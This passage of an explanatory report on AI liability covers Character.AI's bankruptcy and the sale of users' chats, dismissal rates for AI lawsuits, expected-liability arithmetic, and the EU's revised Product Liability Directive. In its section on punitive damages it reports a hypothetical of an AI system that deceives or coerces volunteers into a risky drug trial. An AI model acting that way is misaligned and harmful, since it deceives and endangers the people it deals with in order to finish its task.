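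The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The buyer gets the app and the models without the old debts, and creditors make their claims against the sale proceeds instead. This raises the price, since few people would bid for a company with an unknown number of wrongful death suits attached. Such a sale is hardest on people who don't yet know they have a claim, such as parents who learn a year later that their child used the app.

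Governments are in a better position than private plaintiffs. The automatic stay has an exception for suits that enforce public safety or consumer protection laws, so a state can continue its case and ask a court to order changes to the product. The court can also set a penalty, but the state has to seek payment alongside other creditors. Kentucky's attorney general, for example, accuses Character Technologies of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and using it to improve its model. A bankruptcy filing does not by itself stop a case of that kind.

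The stay does not normally protect other defendants, so suits against Google could continue if Character went bankrupt. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a license to Character's technology and the return of its founders, and much of the money went to the startup's investors and employees. Garcia sued two months later, and the judge kept Google in the case. Families that haven't settled can still try the same arguments against Google. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, a bankruptcy plan can't wipe out claims against a solvent third party such as Google unless the claimants agree.

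Without Google, the families would have had claims against a company that was close to judgment-proof.

### What sank the company

Character.AI explained its bankruptcy differently to the press and to the court. In the press announcement, chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court application the next day, the company listed high costs first, saying that these, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support its business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). According to the summary in Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company said in the filing that high development costs sank it.

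The figures support the second version. Bot Mutiny relays them from the news site 404 Media, which read a declaration by Adams.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total, about $7 million a month |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total, about $2.5 million a month |
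| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

In 2026 computing and staff cost the company about $9.5 million a month. Even if revenue had stayed at its all-time high, the company would have lost over $4 million a month before legal fees.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the legal bills. With revenue at its peak and a loss of $9 million, everything other than computing and staff, including rent, marketing, app store fees and lawyers, could have cost at most about $4.8 million a month. The limit isn't firm because one-off settlement payments might not appear in a monthly loss, but computing was clearly the largest cost.

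Lawsuits can also hurt a company by deterring investors. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the startup was worth $1 billion in 2023. Other AI developers with heavy losses have survived by raising more money, but investors may have been reluctant to fund a company that several families blamed for the death or injury of a child. However, according to Koebler, the company said in its own filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can drive a careless AI company out of business.

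### Who bought the app and the chats

In 2025, Disney sent Character Technologies a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Disney later made the opening bid in the company's bankruptcy, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to its technology. An opening bidder of this kind, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price and usually gets a fee if someone outbids it.

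In October, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals had to offer at least $21.7 million. The states said bids from $15.2 million upward would have left creditors better off than Disney's, probably because Disney had already paid part of its price. They also wanted the court to look at Disney's $700,000 fee. The judge approved bidding rules on November 4.

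A far larger fight followed over the users' conversations. On November 14 the company named a second opening bidder for the app and its user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required the company to name it as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The bidder offered $10 million, and *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the offer put no privacy limits on the buyer.

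The data in Character.AI's proposed asset sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Children had told the chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete any of the data (Duncan, for Oregon's justice department, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the objection, and at their urging the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

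Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney got its license and some of Character.ai's legal claims for the original $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court set a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

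The promise about minors' accounts is a real gain, and the states deserve most of the credit. A single user worried about how a stranger might use her chats would have had trouble showing a concrete injury in an ordinary federal suit. But Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not remove it from a model already trained on it, and the models are part of the sale. The states cited two Federal Trade Commission cases, against a weight-loss app for children and a photo app, that required the companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data.

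The creditors did less well. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash. Disney's $20 million brings the total to at most $44.7 million, or between 45 and 89 cents per dollar of the company's declared liabilities. Secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers are paid first from that money, and the liabilities will grow if new families come forward.

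### Whether the suits made chatbots safer

Character Technologies changed its app repeatedly after families sued. In the week that Garcia filed her suit in October 2024, it announced a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. Days after the Texas suit, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18, and the ban took full effect the next month. Giella reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its peers' in many respects.

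OpenAI moved even faster after Adam Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025. It promised parental controls a week later and launched them on September 29. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager may be in serious distress.

The lawsuits very likely contributed to the first of these changes, given how quickly they came. But by late 2025 the companies were under pressure from several directions. In August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots and children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character Technologies announced its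 own ban. The announcement mentioned press reports and questions from regulators. The company also gave up little by imposing the ban, since it said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

Meta made similar changes when no family had brought a well-known suit against it over a chatbot. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and within weeks the company said it was training them not to. In October it announced parental controls for its AI characters. Press coverage and political pressure alone can evidently produce such changes.

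But the families' suits helped to create that pressure. Garcia, the Texas mother and Matthew Raine testified at the same Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, and OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages that morning. A lawsuit can attract attention before any judge has ruled on it, so some of its effect doesn't depend on surviving a motion to dismiss. That effect is strongest when the victim is a child and the transcript is shocking. It would do little for someone harmed by a dull, technical failure, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

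New safety features also don't always work. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around OpenAI's parental controls in minutes by signing out and opening a new account.

### What happened to the social media companies

The social media litigation is a few years ahead of the chatbot suits and has many of the same lawyers, defendants and legal arguments. On October 13, 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on a large group of suits by young people who blamed Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat for addiction and other harm. She rejected the product liability claims because the platforms didn't legally count as products. She let the negligence claims go ahead, along with a claim that Meta had hidden the dangers. She also held that Section 230 and the First Amendment did not bar the claims at that stage, since the plaintiffs objected to features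 such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts.

The first trial began in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who appeared in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Snap and TikTok settled with her just before the trial on undisclosed terms. On March 25 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million.

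OpenAI argues in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. Even if the judge accepts this, the plaintiffs could still win with a negligence claim, as the social media plaintiffs did at trial after losing the same argument in 2023. The social media plaintiffs had to prove carelessness, and they could because discovery had given them Meta's own research and messages.

Meta takes in $4.2 million about every eleven minutes, so the verdict matters mainly because more than 2,000 similar suits are still pending. A jury award gives both sides a rough idea of what the other suits might be worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs won as much as Kaley, Meta would owe $8.4 billion. They won't all win, since some used the apps less or had other serious problems, and an appeals court may reduce or overturn the first award.

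States did better in court. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled New Mexico's residents about the safety of its platforms and set penalties of $375 million. In August 2026 Meta also settled with the states, 33 of which had sued it together in federal court in October 2023.

By then Meta had already moved teenagers on Instagram into restricted accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message them. It made the change in September 2024. As with the chatbots, the lawsuits were only one possible cause, because the Senate had passed a children's online safety bill that July. A 2025 review led by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and found that 64 percent were ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings.

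The social media cases took two years and five months to go from Kuhl's ruling to a verdict. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases ruled on the complaints in early 2027 and the first case took as long to reach a verdict, the verdict would come in mid-2029. That would be more than three years after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

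## How often AI suits are dismissed, and what that does to a developer's incentives

A company deciding how much to spend on safety has to guess, years before any verdict, what a harmful product will cost it. That guess depends partly on how likely a judge is to dismiss a lawsuit before discovery. Several groups have counted AI lawsuits, but hardly any recorded how the suits ended, and there seems to be no published dismissal rate for AI suits as a whole.

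### What the counts cover

AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* counts 168 AI cases in federal trial courts, with 7 filed in 2022, 19 in 2023, 22 in 2024, 94 in 2025 and 26 in the first months of 2026. OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of them. The wiki took its figures from *AI Litigation Trends: Rapid Growth and Emerging Patterns*, an April 2026 article on JD Supra, a site where law firms post commentary. The figures cover when, where and whom people sued, but not who won.

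That total is out of date. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) shows 139 copyright suits alone by August 31, 2026. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), a consulting firm's quarterly tally, adds 42 new AI suits of all kinds between April and June, up 35 percent from the previous quarter. People who count these cases also define an AI case differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* gives 184 federal trial court decisions for 2024, while AI Law Wiki lists only 48 cases filed by the end of that year.

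Researchers have assembled larger collections of AI cases, mostly to learn what the disputes are about. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes AI on Trial, a set of 500 court and agency cases from 39 countries and other jurisdictions, coded by place, court, issue and year. The largest group, 92 cases, concerns lawyers and judges themselves, including a Brazilian lawyer whose petition cited 43 precedents that a chatbot had invented. *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation* (Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni, 2025) sorts 347 American cases by subject. A third concerned security failures such as data breaches, and 5.5 percent concerned biased algorithms. Neither study recorded the cases' results.

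For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) read, or had a language model classify, 559 federal court opinions issued up to April 2026. In 217 of these, AI was only a tool somebody had used in the litigation, usually to write a bad brief. The other 342 were about AI products and companies. From their reading of the opinions, Yu and Hutson conclude that hurdles such as standing and arbitration often ended a claim before any judge considered the harm, but they give no rate.

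*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys injury cases over technologies from railroads to digital platforms. It examines how courts treat industry safety standards, so it can't be used to estimate a dismissal rate for AI suits.

The only count of outcomes is small and covers one kind of AI suit. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) covers suits by investors who said companies had misled them about AI. Between January 2023 and June 2025, judges ruled on nine motions to dismiss in these suits and granted all nine at least in part. In securities class actions generally, judges grant 49.6 percent of such motions in full and another 24.2 percent in part, according to the National Law Review. At those rates, judges would grant nine in a row at least in part about one time in fifteen, so the count is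 only weak evidence that AI suits fare worse than others.

Investors also face stricter pleading rules than injured people do, because Congress tightened the rules for investor suits in 1995. The nine rulings are more useful for showing why some claims survived. Investors in GigaCloud, which had advertised "complex AI software", were allowed to proceed because employees had told the investors' lawyers that staff did the computations by hand. Investors in Tesla also had a witness, but the judge found the account too vague.

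### A baseline from ordinary lawsuits

Without a dismissal rate for AI suits, the best comparison is with ordinary federal litigation. In *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011) examined rulings from the first half of 2010 in 23 federal trial courts, which handled about half of all federal civil cases. They left out prisoners and people without lawyers. Judges granted the motion in full or in part in 75 percent of the rulings. Law Street Media's *Will Your Lawsuit Survive Dismissal?* suggests a similar rate more recently, reporting that half of federal motions to dismiss since 2015 succeeded completely and another quarter in part.

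The 75 percent figure is less bleak for plaintiffs than it sounds, because a motion granted in part can be a good result for them. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* dismissed one claim for good and let nearly everything else go ahead. In The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the court largely denied the motion to dismiss, as Jones Walker notes, but threw out some claims. Both rulings would count towards the 75 percent, as would Tamlyn Hunt's complete defeat.

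Many plaintiffs also try again after a dismissal. In *Update on Resolution of Rule 12(b)(6) Motions Granted with Leave to Amend*, Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011) found that plaintiffs filed a new complaint in 64 percent of the 543 cases where the judge had allowed one. Counting these second attempts lowered the defendants' win rate in 2010 from 75 to 63 percent.

Their tables give final results for 103 rulings in injury (tort) suits from 2010. Defendants won at least part of the motion in 62 of them, but a plaintiff lost every claim in only 20, or about one in five, counting only dismissals on this ground. Defendants don't file such a motion in most ordinary cases, although AI developers seem to do so in most of the important suits.

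There are reasons to expect AI plaintiffs to do worse than that. Cecil and colleagues warn that their results don't rule out a bigger effect of the plausibility standard on plaintiffs who need facts that only the defendant has, as xAI did in its suit against OpenAI. The figures also exclude dismissals for lack of standing, which ended many of the early privacy suits. The main figures leave out people who sue without a lawyer, who lost about 85 percent of the time, so a tracker that includes them will make AI suits look weaker than they are.

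### Cases the counts miss

Between 2 and 5 percent of American civil cases are in federal court, according to *Twombly and Iqbal at the State Level*. A federal count therefore leaves out most of the suits that matter for safety, including the 33 ChatGPT cases before one judge in San Francisco. It also leaves out cases that went to arbitration, such as the Texas family's case against Character Technologies, because arbitrators work in private.

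When the two sides settle a federal suit, the plaintiff normally agrees to dismiss it, so the court's records show a dismissal. A count of cases marked "dismissed" would therefore include Megan Garcia's settlement alongside Hunt's defeat. Conversely, refiling can hide a dismissal. A judge dismissed Derek Mobley's suit against Workday in January 2024, but Mobley refiled, and the case is now a nationwide collective action. A useful dataset would have to record why a judge dismissed a claim, whether the plaintiff refiled, and whether anyone paid.

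Even that dataset would not distinguish bad claims from good claims that lack evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that AI cases often end in dismissal or settlement because the decisive facts are in a company's models and logs.

The largest gap is the suits that nobody files. A person may not know that software played any part in a rejected insurance claim or a wrong diagnosis. Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions they collected with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI failures. About a quarter of the incidents (261) were classed as safety failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Only 38 opinions concerned harmful conduct such as negligence. This comparison doesn't measure missing lawsuits, because incidents and opinions are different things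 and much of what enters the database depends on press coverage. A rough measure does exist for medicine. Harvard researchers who reviewed New York hospital records found in 1991 that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim.

### What a developer can expect to pay

Dismissals affect safety through expected liability, the amount a developer can expect to pay for a harm on average, after allowing for the chance that it never pays. A simple formula captures most of it:

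**expected liability = harm × chance that someone sues × chance that the suit passes the pleading stage × chance of payment after that × share of the harm paid**

In an invented example, a flaw in a chatbot will cause $10 million of harm unless the developer fixes it. The victims have a 0.3 chance of suing, their suit has a 0.5 chance of passing the pleading stage, and they then have a 0.6 chance of winning or settling. If they do, they recover 70 percent of their losses.

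$10 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = $630,000

Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent the $10 million harm. Installing it would leave the public $8 million better off but the developer $1.37 million worse off, so a company that cared only about money would not install it. At these odds, such a company would still install any safeguard that costs less than 6.3 cents per dollar of harm prevented, such as one that prevents four of these harms for $2 million.

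The next table changes one invented figure at a time.

| Change | Expected liability |
|---|---|
| None | $630,000 |
| Plaintiffs who get paid recover the whole harm | $900,000 |
| Every suit that passes the pleading stage leads to payment | $1.05 million |
| Every suit passes the pleading stage | $1.26 million |
| All the victims sue | $2.1 million |

Abolishing motions to dismiss would double the developer's expected liability, but the safeguard would still cost the developer more than it saved. The only single change that would make it worthwhile is for every victim to sue. This is partly because of the numbers chosen, since the chance of a suit is the lowest of the probabilities and can rise the most. But the true chance of a suit may be much lower than 0.3. If people hurt by a chatbot sued as rarely as the New York patients did, at a rate of about 1.5 percent, the developer's expected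 liability would be $31,500.

For ordinary injuries, however, the chance of getting past the pleading stage may be higher than 0.5. If it were 0.8, as in the 2010 tort rulings, expected liability would be about $1 million. That chance is also hard to change by revising the pleading rules. *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal* cites a fairly precise earlier estimate that *Twombly* had no effect on dismissals, which suggests that reversing the decision would not save many ordinary suits.

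Still, the pleading stage matters more than the table implies, for two reasons. The first is that it influences whether people sue at all. Injured people in the United States usually hire a lawyer who takes about a third of any winnings and nothing if the case fails. With the invented odds, a person who had suffered $500,000 of harm would recover $105,000 on average. The lawyer's share would average $35,000, which would not cover the expert witnesses, so no lawyer would take the case and the chance of a suit would be close to zero. If easier pleading attracted enough lawyers to raise the chance of a suit over the $10 million harm from 0.3 to 0.5, and no suits were lost at the pleading stage, expected liability would rise to $2.1 million and the developer would install the safeguard.

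The second reason is the developer's own legal costs, which the formula leaves out. If discovery cost the company $2 million, its expected cost would rise from the original $630,000 to $930,000. If no suits were dismissed at the pleading stage, the company would face discovery in every suit and could expect to spend $1.86 million, nearly the price of the safeguard. The formula also omits bad publicity, which seems to have led Character Technologies and OpenAI to change their products within weeks of a suit, long before any judge had ruled.

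An average dismissal rate can also mislead, because a developer needs to know the rate for the particular harm that its safeguard would prevent. Suppose judges let every suit over a user's death go ahead and dismissed every suit over a general danger to the public. With equal numbers of each, the average dismissal rate would be one half. The developer would have a strong reason to prevent deaths but no legal reason to reduce the general danger, because its expected liability for that danger would be zero however high the other chances were.

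In copyright, by contrast, Anthropic agreed to pay far more than the harm it caused: about $3,000 for each pirated work, perhaps a hundred times the price of a book. Yu and Hutson note that plaintiffs favor claims about data collection, disclosure and marketing because existing law gives them clearer rights or fixed damages in those areas. A developer that responds sensibly to these incentives will take more care over where it gets its books than over what its chatbot tells a sick person.

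Suits that survive the pleading stage can still fail for lack of evidence. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to match suspects to DNA samples. Judges refused in 21 of them. AI plaintiffs may do better, because a plaintiff in a civil suit usually has broader rights to evidence than a criminal defendant. But an AI company may have replaced the model by the time an expert gets to test it. Source code can be important evidence. After a judge forced the release of the code of a similar program, FST, an audit found that it left out some of the data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, which nobody could have seen from the published description of the method.

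### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The formula assumes that the developer can pay, but some harms would be too large. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a judgment-proof company, one that could cause more harm than its assets and insurance would cover, takes too little care because it ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for.

Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and there is a one in a thousand chance that its model will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The public's expected loss is $1 billion. The developer can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $20 million, even if every victim sues and wins. It would refuse to spend $100 million to remove the risk, though doing so would save the public ten times that amount on average. It would also gain nothing from a measure that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, since either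 would bankrupt it.

Companies can go bankrupt without a catastrophe. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy with estimated liabilities of no more than $100 million. Compulsory insurance would help with losses of that size, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Say that a company has $1 billion, that an accident would cost $10 billion, and that a $95 million safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose $100 million without the safeguard. With it, the company expects to lose $105 million, because it spends $95 million and still has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so it buys the safeguard,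 spending $95 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. This works only if the court can tell afterwards what reasonable care required, and with a new kind of AI model, even the experts may not agree.

### Charging more for the harms that reach court

One remedy for the harms that never reach court is to award higher damages for those that do. *Punitive Damages* (1998), by Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, proposed that courts divide the harm by the chance that the defendant would have to pay for it. In the invented example, the chances of a suit, of its surviving the pleading stage and of a payment are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 9 percent. The rule therefore gives damages of about $111 million for the $10 million harm. The developer would then expect to pay $10 million on average, far more than the $2 million cost of the safeguard.

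American courts don't apply this rule. Most states allow punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish and deter) only for malicious or reckless conduct, and some cap them. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the actual damages would seldom be constitutional, and the award in the invented example slightly exceeds that ratio. A jury would also have to estimate how many other victims never sued. If the harm is large, multiplying the damages may only bankrupt the company sooner.

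The rule would not help with a catastrophe either, because everyone would know who had caused it. The problem then is that the company could not pay the damages or, in the worst case, that nobody would be left to sue. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in 2027, Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe early, when a smaller accident reveals it.

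In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The harm might be modest, but the incident would be a warning about what a more capable system could do. Under Weil's proposal, the patients could recover punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer had risked, without proving that anyone at the company was malicious or reckless.

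Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing the system created a one in ten thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million. If such a system would typically cause four smaller accidents, the developer should pay an extra $25 million for each, beyond ordinary damages. It would then pay for the risk while it still had the money, and would have a reason to reduce it beforehand.

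Weil's proposal deals with the judgment-proof problem more directly than anything else in tort law, but judges and juries would find it hard to apply. Nobody knows how to tell a one in ten thousand chance from one in a million, even though the award would differ by a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court also held in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. However, the Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's approach. This was one reason the Court upheld a 1993 award of $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages.

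Weil's remedy also requires an injured plaintiff, so it doesn't cover pure near misses. If the system in the clinical trial had tried to deceive volunteers and a nurse had stopped it, the public would have learned just as much about the danger, but nobody could have sued the developer.

### The dispute over what tort law can do

Weil wants strict liability for harms that arise from the distinctive dangers of advanced AI. A negligence case depends on whether the company skipped an identifiable precaution, such as a standard test. Weil thinks courts will be reluctant to consider whether a company should have built or released the model at all. A developer could take every customary precaution and still create a serious risk to other people, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe.

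Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because AI models bring benefits that their developers can't charge for. A model might earn its developer $20 million, give the public another $100 million in free benefits, and cause $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million and withdraw the model, so the public would lose $100 million in benefits to avoid $30 million of harm. Under negligence a developer who took reasonable care would not be liable and could keep offering the model. That is better for the public as a whole in this case, but the victims would go uncompensated unless the law provided for them in some other way.

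Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in the worst cases by borrowing an idea from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail for no apparent reason, a jury may conclude that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Similarly, when a model does something close to a crime or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The proposal would also have courts recognize a duty of care for some purely financial or emotional injuries when the model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

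For the plaintiffs who most need facts from inside the company, this would raise two terms in the formula, the chance of passing the pleading stage and the chance of payment afterwards. It would do less for someone who lost money because of subtle mistakes in a model's advice.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that tort law can make developers less safe, and the invented example shows how. Suppose the developer runs a test, finds the flaw and does nothing. Its own report would be strong evidence against it, so the chance that it has to pay might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and its expected liability from $630,000 to $945,000. Fixing the flaw would cost $2 million, so the developer's cheapest option is not to test. A court can find a developer careless for not testing, but plaintiffs would have trouble showing what a test would have found. No change to the liability rules would remove this incentive, which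 is one reason Ramakrishnan wants outsiders to check developers' safety work as well.

Other critics worry more about unpredictable liability. Yao warns that without a good way to divide blame between users and developers, either victims will get nothing or developers will face exposure so uncertain that it "chills innovation" or pushes them to other countries. Following industry standards doesn't give developers certainty. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance with a safety standard as conclusive, and rarely treat a breach of one as enough for a plaintiff to win. Companies dislike this, but it stops an industry from escaping liability by writing itself a weak standard.

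Liability has driven companies away from useful products before. In the early 1980s, families who blamed the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage sued its makers, and by the end of 1984 only one American company still produced it. Later research mostly didn't support the link. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986 and shielded the makers from most suits.

AI developers show few signs of the same fear. Ramakrishnan writes that the leading companies and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems, while suits against them have been rising quickly. A small company without a legal department might be more easily deterred, but nobody can count the products such companies decided not to launch.

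The legal shield that Ball would give developers in exchange for private oversight is narrow. It would cover only tort claims over misuse by customers, leaving civil rights and consumer protection law unchanged. How the law defines "misuse" would matter a great deal, because OpenAI has already argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by using it without his parents' consent. If the definition included such use, the shield could cover a child's death. Apart from that problem, the exchange might be good for the public. If the private body's inspections prevented even a tenth of the harm, the public would lose little by giving up suits that make a developer pay six cents per dollar of harm.

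The slowness of courts is a harder problem to solve, because AI capabilities spread so fast. Ball estimates that an expensive capability will cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. Mobley waited nearly seventeen months for a ruling that any of his claims could go ahead. By the time a court has decided what care a leading developer should have taken with a new capability, much smaller companies may be selling it, with far less money to pay for any harm it causes.

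## Statutes that change what an injured person must show

Legislatures can change what an injured person has to prove, while judges can change the law only through the cases that reach them. The European Union has done this for defective products of every kind, and California has done it for companion chatbots. Members of Congress have proposed it for AI in general, but none of their bills has passed. Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits.

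### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into their national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and, like that one, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, even if the company gives it away, unless it is open-source and supplied outside any commercial activity.

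Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the directive's rules, which apply to products that first reach the European market after December 8. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on December 9 under neither the old law nor the new one, so the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. Late adoption in other countries would hurt victims, because a person generally can't rely on a directive itself when suing a private company. They would have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for failing to adopt the rules on time.

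A chatbot that was already on the market stays under the old law. Judges will have to decide whether a new model behind the same app is a new product.

### One poisoning in Lisbon and another in Ohio

Suppose a woman in Lisbon takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis. In 2027 she asks a newly launched chatbot how to restart it after a holiday, and it tells her to take her usual dose every day. She does, and spends three weeks in hospital. The same thing happens to a woman in Ohio.

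The woman in Ohio can use strict liability only if the judge accepts that a chatbot is a product, which American courts have not settled. The woman in Lisbon doesn't have to argue that software is a product, but she may face a related objection. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. Her best answer is that the software's function is to compose replies, so a dangerous reply is a fault in how it works.

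Both women need evidence from the company. If the woman in Ohio has to sue for negligence, she must plausibly allege carelessness before she gets discovery. In Lisbon, the judge must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the woman there has presented enough to make her claim plausible. This resembles the American test, but she only has to show that a defect is plausible, rather than carelessness, and her chat transcript and hospital records would probably be enough. She would get fewer documents than an American plaintiff, because the judge can order only what is necessary and proportionate and must take the company's trade secrets into account.

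If the company withholds the evidence, the judge presumes the chatbot was defective, and the company has to prove that it wasn't. American judges can also punish a party that hides evidence, sometimes by treating the disputed fact as proved, but they may choose a milder penalty.

The Lisbon woman could also get a presumption of defect by showing that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, possibly one in the EU's AI Act, or that the injury came from an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect once she shows that one is likely. This lower standard helps more in a country such as Germany, where the judge normally has to be fully convinced, but would be little help in Ohio, where a plaintiff never has to show more than that a fact is more likely than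 not.

Once an injured person has established a defect, the judge presumes that it caused the injury if such injuries typically follow from such defects. Poisoning after an overdose clearly qualifies. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would be harder to fit, since people die by suicide for many reasons, so the presumption may help plaintiffs least in the cases that have drawn the most attention.

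The company could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The standard is objective, so the company's own knowledge is irrelevant, and it gains nothing here by not testing its product. This answers part of Ramakrishnan's worry that liability rewards a developer for not looking for problems. The company also can't rely on its terms of service, because no contract may limit or exclude this liability. It can ask for a smaller award if the woman was also at fault, for instance by ignoring the label on the box.

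She is more likely to win than the woman in Ohio, but will probably win much less. European courts award modest sums for pain, and the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages people from suing. To use invented figures, a €15,000 claim with an 80 percent chance of success costs the developer €12,000 on average, while a $300,000 claim with a 30 percent chance costs it $90,000. The directive could therefore compensate more people while putting less pressure on developers for each injury. Consumer groups could change that by suing on behalf of many people, where EU or national law allows it.

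### The directive that Europe withdrew

The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They don't cover a lost job, a damaged reputation or a company's losses, so Derek Mobley could not have used them against Workday.

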